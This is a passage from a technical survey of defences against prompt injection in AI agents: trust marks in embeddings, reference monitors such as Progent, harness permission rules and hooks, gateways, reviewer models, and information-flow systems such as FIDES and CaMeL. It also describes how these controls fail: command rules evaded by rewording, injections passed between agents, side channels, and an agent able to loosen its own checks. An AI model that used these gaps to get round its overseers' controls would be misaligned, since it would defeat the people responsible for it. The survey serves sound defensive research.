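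To measure the effect, Zverev and colleagues used a test of instruction-data separation from their earlier work. Each of its 9,160 examples has an instruction, some data, and an unrelated extra command, called a probe, that tells the model to do something with a recognisable result. The model runs once with the probe in the instruction, where it should obey, and once with the probe in the data, where it shouldn't. The separation score is

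S = (cases where it obeys the probe in the instruction but not in the data) / (cases where it obeys the probe in the instruction)

If a model obeys 600 of 1,000 probes when they appear in the instruction, and ignores 420 of those 600 when they appear in the data, its separation score is 70%. The table shows these scores for four of the six models.

| Model | Delimiters | Segment embeddings | Rotation |
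|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 |

None of these models had seen an attack in training, so the improvement comes from the rotation. Still, even the best of them obeyed roughly a fifth of the probes they should have ignored, and nobody had tried to make those probes persuasive. The score also leaves out cases where the model ignores the probe in the instruction. Mistral 7B gained the most from rotation, 44.1 points, but the share of probes it obeyed in the instruction fell from 45.0% to 25.3%, so its gain is harder to interpret. (Kariyappa and Suh used the same test. With preference training, AIR had the best separation and utility on all three of their models.)

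Rotation also reduced the success of static attacks, though unevenly. On one benchmark of injections in emails, web pages and tables, the average success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On the attacks that StruQ introduced, it fell from 47.0% to 8.1% for Qwen3 8B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B.

Segment embeddings cut the attack success rate by about 16 points in the tests by Wu and colleagues, but by only about one point in those by Zverev and colleagues. Both teams trained Llama 2 13B without attacks and tested it on nearly the same injections. One possible reason for the difference is that the delimiter models tested by Zverev and colleagues also had a prompt explaining which parts were data. The method may also be sensitive to small choices in training. Kariyappa and Suh had to make the initial segment vectors five times larger for Qwen, because the model's internal vectors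 are so large that segment vectors of the usual size barely changed them.

Another possible reason is that the mark fades in later layers. Zverev and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell whether a token belonged to an instruction or to data from Llama 3.1 8B's internal vectors. With segment embeddings, the classifiers were perfectly accurate at the input, but in later layers their accuracy fell to about the level of the delimiter model. With rotation, they stayed more accurate throughout. This fits the reasoning behind AIR, although no study covered here compares AIR directly with rotation.

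### Genuine marks that the model ignores

One experiment on the rotated models shows that the mark affects behaviour. Zverev and colleagues took 1,000 examples with a probe in the data and switched the probe's tokens back to instruction embeddings, leaving everything else the same. The models obeyed the probe almost twice as often. However, they had also obeyed some probes whose tokens carried the correct data mark.

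*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that obedience comes from training. It compares versions of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, that differ only in their training. All use the same mark, a separate message role for untrusted data, which was equally hard to forge in each version. A second model, trained specifically to break each version, made ten attempts at each of 1,024 cases. It succeeded in 97.9% of cases with no defence, 94.0% after Meta-SecAlign's training, and 9.0% after SecOPD's.

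Their method gives feedback on each token instead of on the whole response. This helps when a response does the user's task and also follows the injection, since neither "good" nor "bad" describes all of it. During training, the model answers an input that contains an injection. A frozen copy of the original model then scores each token of the answer, but it sees the input without the injection. The feedback on token zₜ is

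Aₜ = log π₀(zₜ | clean input) − log π(zₜ | attacked input)

where both probabilities also take into account the tokens already written. If the frozen copy gives a token a 20% chance and the model in training gives it 10%, the feedback is +0.7 and the token becomes more likely. If the frozen copy gives it only 0.1%, because nothing in the clean input calls for it, the feedback is −4.6 and the token becomes less likely. On AgentDojo, where the attack was static, the new method's success rate of 4.7% was hardly better than Meta-SecAlign's 5.5%, so it isn't clear how much of the gain carries over to agents.

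Ordinary role labels have a similar problem. Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on identical web text under five different role labels, so the classifiers could learn only the labels' effect inside the model. When the researchers removed every label from a conversation, the classifiers still scored passages in the style of the model's reasoning as 83% reasoning. In three models, they scored text in the style of a user as 79% to 88% user even under the tool label. Marking every token might make the label harder to miss, but the model may not act on a mark even if a classifier can read it. Segment embeddings, for example, were perfectly readable at the input but did not improve the separation score.

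It may be impossible to guarantee that a model always heeds such a mark. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no model can perfectly prevent prompt injection if it processes instructions and data in a shared internal space. Part of their proof concerns how well anyone could tell a token's source from its vector. If trusted and untrusted tokens are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

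P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV measures how far apart the two sets of vectors are, from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. If TV is 0.9, even an ideal judge is wrong 5% of the time.

For input vectors, the proof assumes that each token has the same embedding wherever it appears, which is true with delimiters but not with segment embeddings or rotation. For later layers, Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the vectors overlap. They also group segment markers with position signals and tokens that can be forged, but that description doesn't fit an index that the harness sets. Their argument about training is harder to rebut: an attacker can phrase the same content in endless ways, and a finite amount of training can't ensure that the model treats all of them alike. This is a reason to doubt any guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a well-trained model will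 fail. They exempt designs that enforce the separation, such as models that block attention from untrusted tokens to trusted computation, and programs outside the model that decide which tool calls to allow.

### Using marks in real agents

A company that reaches a model through a provider's API can't add any of these marks because it has no access to the weights, so it depends on what the provider has built. *Meta-SecAlign* notes that the comparable defences in industry are proprietary. It is therefore unclear whether any commercial model uses segment embeddings, AIR or rotation. A company that runs its own open-weight model has more options, including the defended Llama models, which are available under commercial licences.

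Such a company would need only modest computing power for the training, at least for small models. Zverev and colleagues trained each of theirs in two to three hours on eight H100 chips. *SecPO* (2026), a newer method, took 18 hours on 16 H200 chips for an 8-billion-parameter model. In it, one language model keeps writing better injections while another judges which ones work. The company would have to repeat the training whenever it changed models. For the deeper marks, it would also need serving software that passes each token's privilege level to the model.

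The evidence for those deeper marks comes from single exchanges with models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. Meta-SecAlign was tested on agents and on models of up to 109 billion parameters, but it marks untrusted text only with a message role. Rotation has two trust levels, AIR's tests used three, and segment embeddings have four by default. More are possible in principle, but the model would need training to rank them all.

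Some sources don't suit any fixed trust level. A skill written by a stranger is useless if the harness marks it as data, but marking it as an instruction gives the stranger the same authority as the user. Emails pose a similar problem when the user wants the agent to act on them, because legitimate and hostile requests get the same mark. Chen and colleagues state that Meta-SecAlign offers no protection when the agent itself must decide which part of its input to follow.

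Information also loses its mark when the model restates it. Suppose an agent reads a hostile document and copies one of the document's instructions into its to-do list. Segment embeddings and AIR would mark the list as the model's own output, because the model wrote it. To mark the list as untrusted, the harness would need to record that the list drew on the document.

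## Checking tool calls against rules outside the model

Most of the placements described so far leave the final decision to the model. The alternative is to accept that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, and to use software that the model can't change to check each tool call before it runs.

### The reference monitor

Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor. The idea appears in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine and did nothing about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could run programs on it. The report proposed that whenever a program tried to use data, a device or another program, the reference monitor would check the attempt against a list of what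 the program's user was allowed to do.

An agent that has read a hostile document poses a similar problem, since it already has an account and tools, and a stranger may be steering it. Anderson's three requirements for the check still apply:

- It must always run. If some programs can skip it, those programs become part of the security system and have to meet the same standards.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
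- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson showed how security failed on one Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the confinement stopped whenever the operating system did something on the program's behalf, such as reading a file. With 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, the operating system was far too large to verify as part of the check.

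A language model can't meet the third requirement, because nobody can test its response to every possible document, but a rule that email may go only to company addresses can meet it easily. Where engineers put the check determines whether it always runs and whether anyone can tamper with it.

### One email, step by step

Suppose the vendor's document has fooled the agent into trying to email the price list to the stranger. The company's reference monitor allows email only to the company's own addresses, so it blocks the message.

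1. The model writes a structured request that names the email tool and gives a recipient, a subject and a body.
2. The harness, or a server between the harness and the email tool, holds the request and passes it to the monitor. Nothing has run yet.
3. The monitor gathers the facts that the rule needs. It can take the recipient from the request itself, because the email will go to exactly that address. It gets other facts, such as which employee the agent is working for, from a source that the agent can't write to.
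4. The monitor evaluates the rule and finds that the stranger's address is outside the company.
5. The monitor can allow the call, deny it, or hold it until a person decides. Here it denies the call.
6. The harness adds the outcome to the prompt. For an allowed call this is the tool's result, and for a denied call it is an error message, usually with a reason.

The monitor then allows the agent to email the summary to the colleague. The model doesn't have to recognise the attack.

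### Progent's rules for a single task

A company-wide rule has to be loose enough for every task that employees might request, so it permits far more than any one task needs. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, instead give each task its own policy, which allows only the calls that the task requires. Each rule names a tool, states whether it allows or forbids the call, and sets conditions on the call's arguments. In simplified notation, the rules for the vendor example might be:

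```
forbid send_email  when recipient is outside company.example
allow  read_file   when path = "vendor_proposal.pdf"
allow  send_email  when recipient = "dana@company.example"
```

The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, or match a text pattern. Progent checks the rules that forbid calls first, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that no rule matches. So the agent can email Dana, the colleague, but not the stranger. It also can't email anyone else in the company or open the price list, because no rule allows it.

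The first rule would be in what Progent calls a generic policy, which people write by hand and which applies to every task. The task's own policy decides only when the generic policy neither allows nor forbids a call. Because no task policy can restrict a call that the generic policy allows, a company should put few allow rules in the generic policy.

A language model writes the task policy. At the start it receives only the list of tools and the employee's request, so the vendor's document can't influence it. The company still depends on the model to interpret the request correctly, but the model does this before the agent reads anything hostile.

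When Progent blocks a call, it replies by default with a reason and an instruction to try other tools or arguments. This helps an agent that made a mistake recover, but it also encourages a misled agent to look for another way to do the same thing, which is harmless only if the policy has no gaps.

### Changing the policy during a task

Some tasks can't have a complete policy at the start. If the employee asks for the summary to go to "whoever manages this vendor", the agent first has to find out who that is. Progent therefore lets a language model propose changes to the policy as the agent works. The model first decides, without seeing the latest tool result, whether the policy might need to change. If so, it reads the result and writes a new policy.

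This second step exposes the policy writer to hostile text, so Progent limits which changes take effect automatically. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A call belongs to this set if at least one allow rule matches it and no forbid rule does. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. To find out which it is, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't.

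Suppose the original policy allows email to anyone in the company, and the agent then learns that Dana manages the vendor. Restricting the recipient to Dana narrows the policy, so Progent applies the change automatically. If hostile text in a document leads the policy writer to add a stranger's address, the solver finds that the new policy permits an email the old one didn't, and the change needs approval. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if the policy writer is misled.

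The approver can still find it hard to decide whether to grant more permission. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the agent legitimately needs permission to read emails and post messages. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Both requests for more permission come from text in an email, and no solver can determine which one the user would want. The approver isn't asked often, though, since only 6% of policy updates in the AgentDojo tests expanded the agent's permissions.

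### What Progent's tests showed

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of injections against agents with tools, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that Progent preserved utility on both benchmarks, though they give the utility results only in charts.

The AgentDojo results also show how much each part of the design contributes:

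| Policy setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates on, a person reviews the initial policy and every expansion | 0% |

Most of the protection comes from the initial policy. The main results come from runs with automatic approval, which simulates a careless user, so they don't test the guarantee that permissions can't grow without approval. They mostly show that GPT-4o is good at working out which calls a task needs. The zero in the last row depends on a reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject a malicious address, which is a lot to expect from a busy employee.

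On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved hostile tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues think even a person couldn't tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. Handwritten rules that included this information reduced the failure rate to zero.

Other models also wrote usable policies, and attack success on AgentDojo was below 5% with every one the researchers tried. The check also helped agents that already resisted injection, cutting attack success from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 4.8% to 0.3% for the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model. The researchers also tried three adaptive attacks, two of which told the policy writer to permit more, and they describe the increase in attack success as marginal.

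Progent's evaluation left out two AgentDojo attacks that tried to make the agent choose a different hotel. Progent can't stop these, because booking a hotel is part of the task and the attacker only changes which one the agent picks. The vendor's document could also persuade the agent to write a misleadingly favourable summary and send it to Dana, and every call would be within the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that Progent leaves text outputs unprotected, and warns that hostile tool results could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The approval step prevents that loosening only if the approver rejects the change.

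### Permission settings and hooks

Coding agents have simpler checks built into the harness. In Claude Code, users and administrators can write rules that deny a tool call, allow it, or make the program ask first. Anthropic states that Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules, so nothing in a prompt or a CLAUDE.md file can change what they permit. The program checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a broad ban overrides a narrow permission. If a rule denies an entire tool, Claude Code normally removes the tool from the prompt.

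For conditions that these rules can't express, a company can write a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before a tool call. The script receives the proposed call as structured data and can block it. One of Anthropic's example hooks blocks edits to certain files and tells Claude why, so that Claude can adjust. A hook can also approve a call, but Claude Code still evaluates the deny and ask rules, so a badly written script can't override a deny rule.

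Such checks are hard to make complete. The example script looks for a file path in the call, so it would miss a shell command that changed the same file. Rules about shell commands have a similar weakness, because they match the command's text and the same program can be run in many ways. A rule against commands that begin with "git push" misses a push with an option between the two words. Claude Code splits combined commands into parts and recognises some common wrappers, but Anthropic still says that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". In Anderson's terms, the check doesn't always run. Adding special cases would also make it harder to verify.

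An agent that can rewrite the files behind a check may also be able to weaken the check. Claude Code, for example, has a mode that skips permission prompts, including those for writing to the folder where projects keep their settings and hook scripts. Anthropic says deny rules still apply in that mode, but recommends it only for isolated environments. Administrators can disable the mode through managed settings that developers can't override.

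### Sandboxes and cloud permissions

An operating-system sandbox restricts the running program instead of checking the command's text, so its limits don't depend on how the command is worded. Anthropic recommends sandboxing for file and network limits that must hold regardless of wording.

A sandbox is limited because it usually has little information about what an action means. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 per transaction but tries to charge $500. If the sandbox permits connections to the payment service, the charge goes through. In the vendor example, a sandbox that lets the agent reach the mail server can't distinguish an email to Dana from an email to the stranger.

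Some sandboxes narrow this gap. Uchibeke describes ceLLMate, a system for agents that use a web browser, which translates web requests into recognisable actions before deciding whether to allow the requests. It blocked all twelve simulated injection attacks in its tests and added 7% to 15% to the running time.

Cloud policy services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google instead run the check where the data is stored. They determine which accounts can read or change which resources. The check can run on every request for a file in cloud storage, no matter which tool or script sends it. But if the agent uses the employee's account, its request for the price list looks the same as the employee's. Shi and colleagues argue that existing policy languages for these services don't suit agents, whose needs change from task to task.

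### Gateways that supply the identity

A gateway suits checks that depend on who is making the request. In the wealth management demonstration by Akidau and colleagues, one agent looks up a client's investments before recommending a trade. With a conventional tool, the model would supply the client's identity as an argument, and a misled model could supply someone else's.

The Redpanda tool has no argument for specifying a client. The agent connects with a credential that the infrastructure issued, and the gateway uses it to identify the client and add the client's identity to the request. A hostile document can cause the model to look up investments, but the model cannot request another client's. This is stronger than checking the requested client against the permitted one, because the model never chooses a client. A denied request returns an ordinary tool error, so the agent cannot negotiate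 over the denial.

The same approach would work in other settings. An HR assistant could have a tool that fetches "my payslip" with no field for an employee number. The approach is less useful when the agent legitimately has to choose the value, as when an employee can email anyone in the company.

The design also makes the gateway hard to bypass. The agents don't hold the keys to their language models, so they can't call the models directly, and each agent's credential limits which message channels it can use. For example, the market research agent can't write to the channel for orders. However, the paper only demonstrates the design and doesn't evaluate it against attacks, and Akidau and colleagues haven't measured how much the gateway slows agents down or adds to their cost.

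Gateways work only if agents have no other route to the tool. One version of Progent runs as a server between an agent and its tools, which makes it easy to install because the agent's code doesn't have to change. Shi and colleagues note that this version can't protect tools built into the agent, since calls to those tools never reach the server. They also offer a software library that covers built-in tools, but developers have to add it to the agent.

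### Pre-action authorization

Uchibeke proposes a common standard for these checks, the Open Agent Passport. A passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and sets limits, such as approved web domains or a maximum payment. Before each tool call, a hook in the harness sends the call to a policy engine. The engine checks that the passport is valid, that it covers this kind of action, and that the call breaks none of the relevant rules. It then signs a record of the decision. If the engine is unavailable, the default is to deny the call.

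Speed is unlikely to be a problem for most agents. In 1,000 requests, the median decision took 53 milliseconds on a cloud server, not counting network travel time. Local evaluation took 174 milliseconds because of how the software starts up.

Uchibeke tested the system with a public game in which players tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. On the easiest level, where the policy allowed any recipient and large amounts, players succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). On the hardest level, with a strict policy and a $5,000 prize, none of the 879 attempts succeeded. The model still often requested transfers, but the policy engine denied every request.

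This result is less informative than it sounds. The paper describes the strict policy as having "zero capabilities, $0 limit", and a policy that permits nothing will stop every attack, along with every legitimate transfer. Another passage says that the policy allowed transfers to approved recipients within set limits, which would make the test more meaningful. Either way, the paper doesn't report whether the agent could still do useful work. The players also chose their own levels, so the two groups may have differed. (Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system and ran the game.)

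The test shows that a fixed rule keeps working after a conversation has persuaded the model. Writing rules that stop bad transfers and allow good ones is harder. Uchibeke acknowledges, for instance, that the current version evaluates each call separately, so an attacker could split a large payment into several small ones. A planned version would keep running totals. The standard also includes an option to ask a person, but the software doesn't implement it yet.

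### A second model as the reviewer

To catch a summary that reveals something confidential, a company can give the policy to a second model that judges what the agent reads, writes or tries to do. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic combines the classifier with fixed rules, so an action that matches an ask rule still goes to the user for approval.

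In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) tried to automate the whole process for two business applications, one for human resources and one for a security team. A language model read each application's design documents and extracted the rules about acceptable inputs and outputs. Software then turned the rules and some examples into instructions for a second model, which labelled each input or output as acceptable or not. Security engineers reviewed the instructions before deployment. By default, the system blocked text that the second model labelled unacceptable.

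The first step missed many rules. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules in the security engineers' policy for the human resources application and 19.4% of those in their policy for the security application. No other model found more than 17.8% for either. Kholkar and Ahuja report that engineers deployed both generated policies after minimal changes, which is surprising given how many rules even the best model missed.

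The reviewers were also unreliable. The table shows how often each one gave the right label, on 100 inputs and 100 outputs per application.

| Reviewer | HR inputs | HR outputs | Security inputs | Security outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 71% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| Gemma-1B | 40% | 32% | 42% | 41% |

Random guessing would get about 50%, so the smallest model did worse than chance. Kholkar and Ahuja consider GPT-4o accurate enough for a first check that sends ambiguous cases to a person. Whether it is depends on the kind of error, and they don't report how many mistakes let bad text through and how many blocked legitimate work. A current model would probably do better than these older ones, but some of the difficulty comes from the policy. The HR instructions list email addresses as personal data to remove, yet one of the paper's worked examples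 accepts a request containing a Gmail address because it counts as anonymised.

If the reviewer runs separately from the agent, the agent can't edit the reviewer's instructions, and a long conversation with the agent need not weaken them. But the reviewer still has to interpret text, which attackers can sometimes word so that it misleads the reviewer too. This can happen even if the reviewer always gives the same verdict on the same input.

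Limiting what the reviewer reads can reduce the risk. A reviewer that sees the employee's request and the proposed email, but not the vendor's document, is less exposed to the attacker, although the agent may have copied hostile text into the email. But the reviewer also lacks context. If the employee asked the agent to return whatever forms the vendor needs, the reviewer can't tell whether the vendor asked for the form the agent is about to send.

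## Tracking where data came from before an action is allowed

A check on a single tool call has no record of what the agent read before making it. Suppose the company lets its agent write to the vendor, and the agent proposes an email to the vendor's sales address with a paragraph about prices. The email is harmless if that paragraph draws only on the vendor's public brochure, but it is a leak if hostile text led the agent to open the company's confidential price list and include its figures. The tool and recipient are the same either way, so a rule based on them must allow both emails or block both. A filter that searches the body for confidential text could easily miss figures the agent has reworded.

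Information-flow control records where data came from. Software labels data when it enters the system, computes a label for everything the agent derives from it, and checks those labels before a tool call runs. A reference monitor still makes the final check, but with more information.

### Labels and Biba's rule

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label. An integrity label is "untrusted" if an attacker could have influenced the data, and "trusted" otherwise. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data.

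When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. If z comes from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where ⊔ is called the join. The join of trusted and untrusted is untrusted. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers that both lists share. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

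Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced a language model's output. The cautious default is therefore to label the output with the join of the labels on everything in the prompt, even if the model ignored most of it.

The rule for using integrity labels comes from Biba's 1977 security model, which Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents. A program that reads low-integrity data drops to that integrity level, and it may not then change anything at a higher level. An agent that has read a stranger's text therefore may not authorise a consequential action, such as a payment. This restriction applies whether or not the text influenced the model, so an attacker cannot bypass it by rewording the text.

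Costa and colleagues add a confidentiality rule, under which data may go only to people listed as its readers. The table shows both labels through the running example, in which the agent has to email Dana a summary of the vendor's document.

| What the agent has read | Integrity of its prompt | Who may read its output |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Also the vendor's document | Untrusted | Staff and the vendor |
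| Also the price list | Untrusted | Staff only |

An email to the stranger breaks both rules. Under the confidentiality rule, the agent may email text based on the vendor's own document to the vendor's sales address, but only if it has not yet opened the price list.

However, Biba's rule also blocks the summary for Dana, because the agent had to read an untrusted document to write it. A company could exempt emails that satisfy the confidentiality rule, which this one does because Dana is allowed to read everything the agent has read. A hostile document could then still make the agent send Dana a pointless email, but it couldn't cause a leak by email.

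### FIDES

Another way to let Dana's email through is to keep the document out of the prompt of the model that chooses actions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the work between a privileged model that has tools and a quarantined model that has none. Only the quarantined model processes untrusted text.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, applies this idea selectively. It handles the running example as follows:

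1. The planner, which is the privileged model, asks to read the vendor's document. The document's label is more restrictive than the prompt's, so FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable, which is also untrusted.
3. The planner proposes an email to Dana with the new variable as its body. FIDES fills in the text and checks the labels before it sends anything.

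The planner chose the action and the recipient from a prompt that contained only trusted text, so the email passes the policy check. A policy can require a trusted recipient and still allow an untrusted body. The hostile instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't open the price list or send email. The instruction could still spoil the summary, such as by making it blank.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a document says. The planner can open the variable that holds the document, but this makes its prompt untrusted. A less risky option is to send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. An attacker may control the answer, but one bit is too short to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it.

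Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with a static attack and GPT-4o. The attack succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent, 21 times against FIDES with its label checks switched off, and never with the checks on. Hiding text from the planner is therefore not enough by itself, since the planner can choose to read it. The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that any AgentDojo attack used, while a company has to guess which fields an attacker will use. Narisetty and colleagues also note that the deployed form of FIDES trusts data that someone forgot to label.

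The protection was expensive. The table gives utility with no attack, as a percentage of tasks.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Labels and checks, nothing hidden | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, utility fell from about 84% to 50% with FIDES, and to 42% with labels and checks alone. Some failures were intended, because many banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. Others came from GPT-4o mixing up variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

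### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, sets the plan before the agent reads anything. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it also repairs a flaw in his own design. In that design, when the quarantined model looks for an email address in a document, hostile text can make it return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the message there without seeing the address.

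In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For the running example, it might write:

```
doc     = read_file("vendor_proposal.pdf")
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this", doc)
send_email(recipient="dana@company.example", body=summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program line by line. For every value, it records the sources and the permitted readers, which CaMeL calls capabilities. On the first line, `doc` gets the vendor's document as its source, with staff and the vendor as readers. On the second line, `summary` inherits both. On the third, the interpreter passes the call and the capabilities of its arguments to a policy, an ordinary Python function that returns "allow" or "deny". Dana's address came from the employee, and Dana may read the summary, so the email goes out. The hostile instruction has no effect on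 the actions, because the program has no line that opens the price list.

To see why the labels matter, suppose the employee makes a riskier request, asking the agent to compare the vendor's offer with the price list and send the result to the contact named in the document.

| Value | Sources | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | Vendor's document | Staff and the vendor |
| Prices | Price list | Staff |
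| Comparison | Vendor's document and price list | Staff |
| Contact's address | Vendor's document | Staff and the vendor |

This time the program itself sends confidential data to an address that an attacker could have supplied. A policy can deny the call for either reason, or have the interpreter ask the employee. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such designs, reproduces the problem with the address. In its example, the injection can't change the outgoing email's subject or body, but the recipient's address keeps the untrusted label of the email it came from.

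According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. These results don't show whether CaMeL or FIDES is the better design, because the FIDES figures above, which show a much larger loss of utility, come from an older and weaker model.

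CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long program may do a lot of work before its last step fails. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. This check can also enforce rules about the order of actions, such as requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the program would break a rule, the privileged model receives that path as feedback and rewrites the program. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs.

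### What the guarantees cover

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, state CaMeL's guarantee in two parts:

- The choice and order of tool calls stay within a program that only the user's instruction and other trusted information determined. Untrusted data can select among branches already in the program, but it can't add new ones.
- Every tool call satisfies the security policy, which can take into account where the call's arguments came from.

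The second part is only as effective as the policy. Without a policy, an attacker can still change the values passed to a legitimate call. The guarantee also doesn't cover misleading summaries, which CaMeL explicitly excludes, or hostile text that the user pastes into the request.

The CaMeL paper also describes side channels, which leak private data through what a program does rather than what it sends. It demonstrates two. In one, an observer learns something from a visible action that depends indirectly on private data. In the other, an attacker triggers an error and learns something from whether the program stops. The paper also discusses a third channel, based on timing, which CaMeL's implementation mitigates.

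FIDES has the same gap. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers direct data flows but not what an observer can infer from the order or timing of tool calls or the size of network messages. They argue that a stronger guarantee would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret. *SPA* (2026) narrows the gap by labelling decisions as well as data. If a secret file determines whether a step runs, the step inherits the file's label. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) recommends replacing Python with a language built for security, partly because Python errors can change which code runs in ways that are hard to analyse. These leaks are probably too slow to reveal a whole price list, but a single bit could reveal whether the company plans to drop a supplier.

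The guarantee can also fail when agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a lead agent running GPT-5.2 to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One subagent read the applicants' records, which contained an injection. The lead agent handled the records as untrusted data, but placed the summary in a written request to a second subagent. Because the lead agent was its user, that subagent treated the whole request as trusted and wrote a program that also emailed the data to a stranger.

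The proposed fix sends instructions between agents separately from untrusted values. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the fix. The vulnerability is real, but the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited it. The fix reduced utility, though less for stronger models.

### Over-tainting

Labels only become more restrictive, so one untrusted item can restrict everything the agent does afterwards. If the agent reads the vendor's document and the employee then asks it to move a meeting, Biba's rule blocks the calendar change, even though the meeting has nothing to do with the vendor. Researchers call this over-tainting or label creep.

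In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied how far a better arrangement of agents could reduce the share of tool calls that introduce a sensitive label or run under one. They simulated thousands of tasks without using a language model. With five agents and 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, routing everything through a central agent, as is common in practice, raised this share by about five percentage points compared with an ideal layout. A ring of agents raised it by about three points.

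Linking agents directly, giving the sensitive tools to a few agents, and spreading the work over more agents all helped. But the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Even the ideal layout left many calls restricted, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design can't solve the problem without some way to relax labels.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established ways to make exceptions to restrictions on data flow. Declassification permits a specific release of secret data, and endorsement lets a program treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose.

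*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES that includes endorsement. PRUDENTIA also gives the planner information about the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid opening a variable when that would block a later step. If an email contains ten tasks, the planner can ask the user to endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

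They also object to the usual practice of measuring the drawbacks of labels against an unprotected agent that never asks for approval, because many real agents already ask a person before every consequential action. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents using OpenAI's o3-mini completed with no human approval.

| Agent | Completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
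| Asks only when labels break a policy | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% |

By this measure, labels let an agent do more by itself. That is a good reason for a company to use them if it would otherwise require approvals, but not if it is content to run an agent unsupervised. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that people approve and refuse correctly. Endorsement makes that assumption riskier, because a user who endorses an email without noticing one hostile line makes the whole email trusted.

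### Estimating which data mattered

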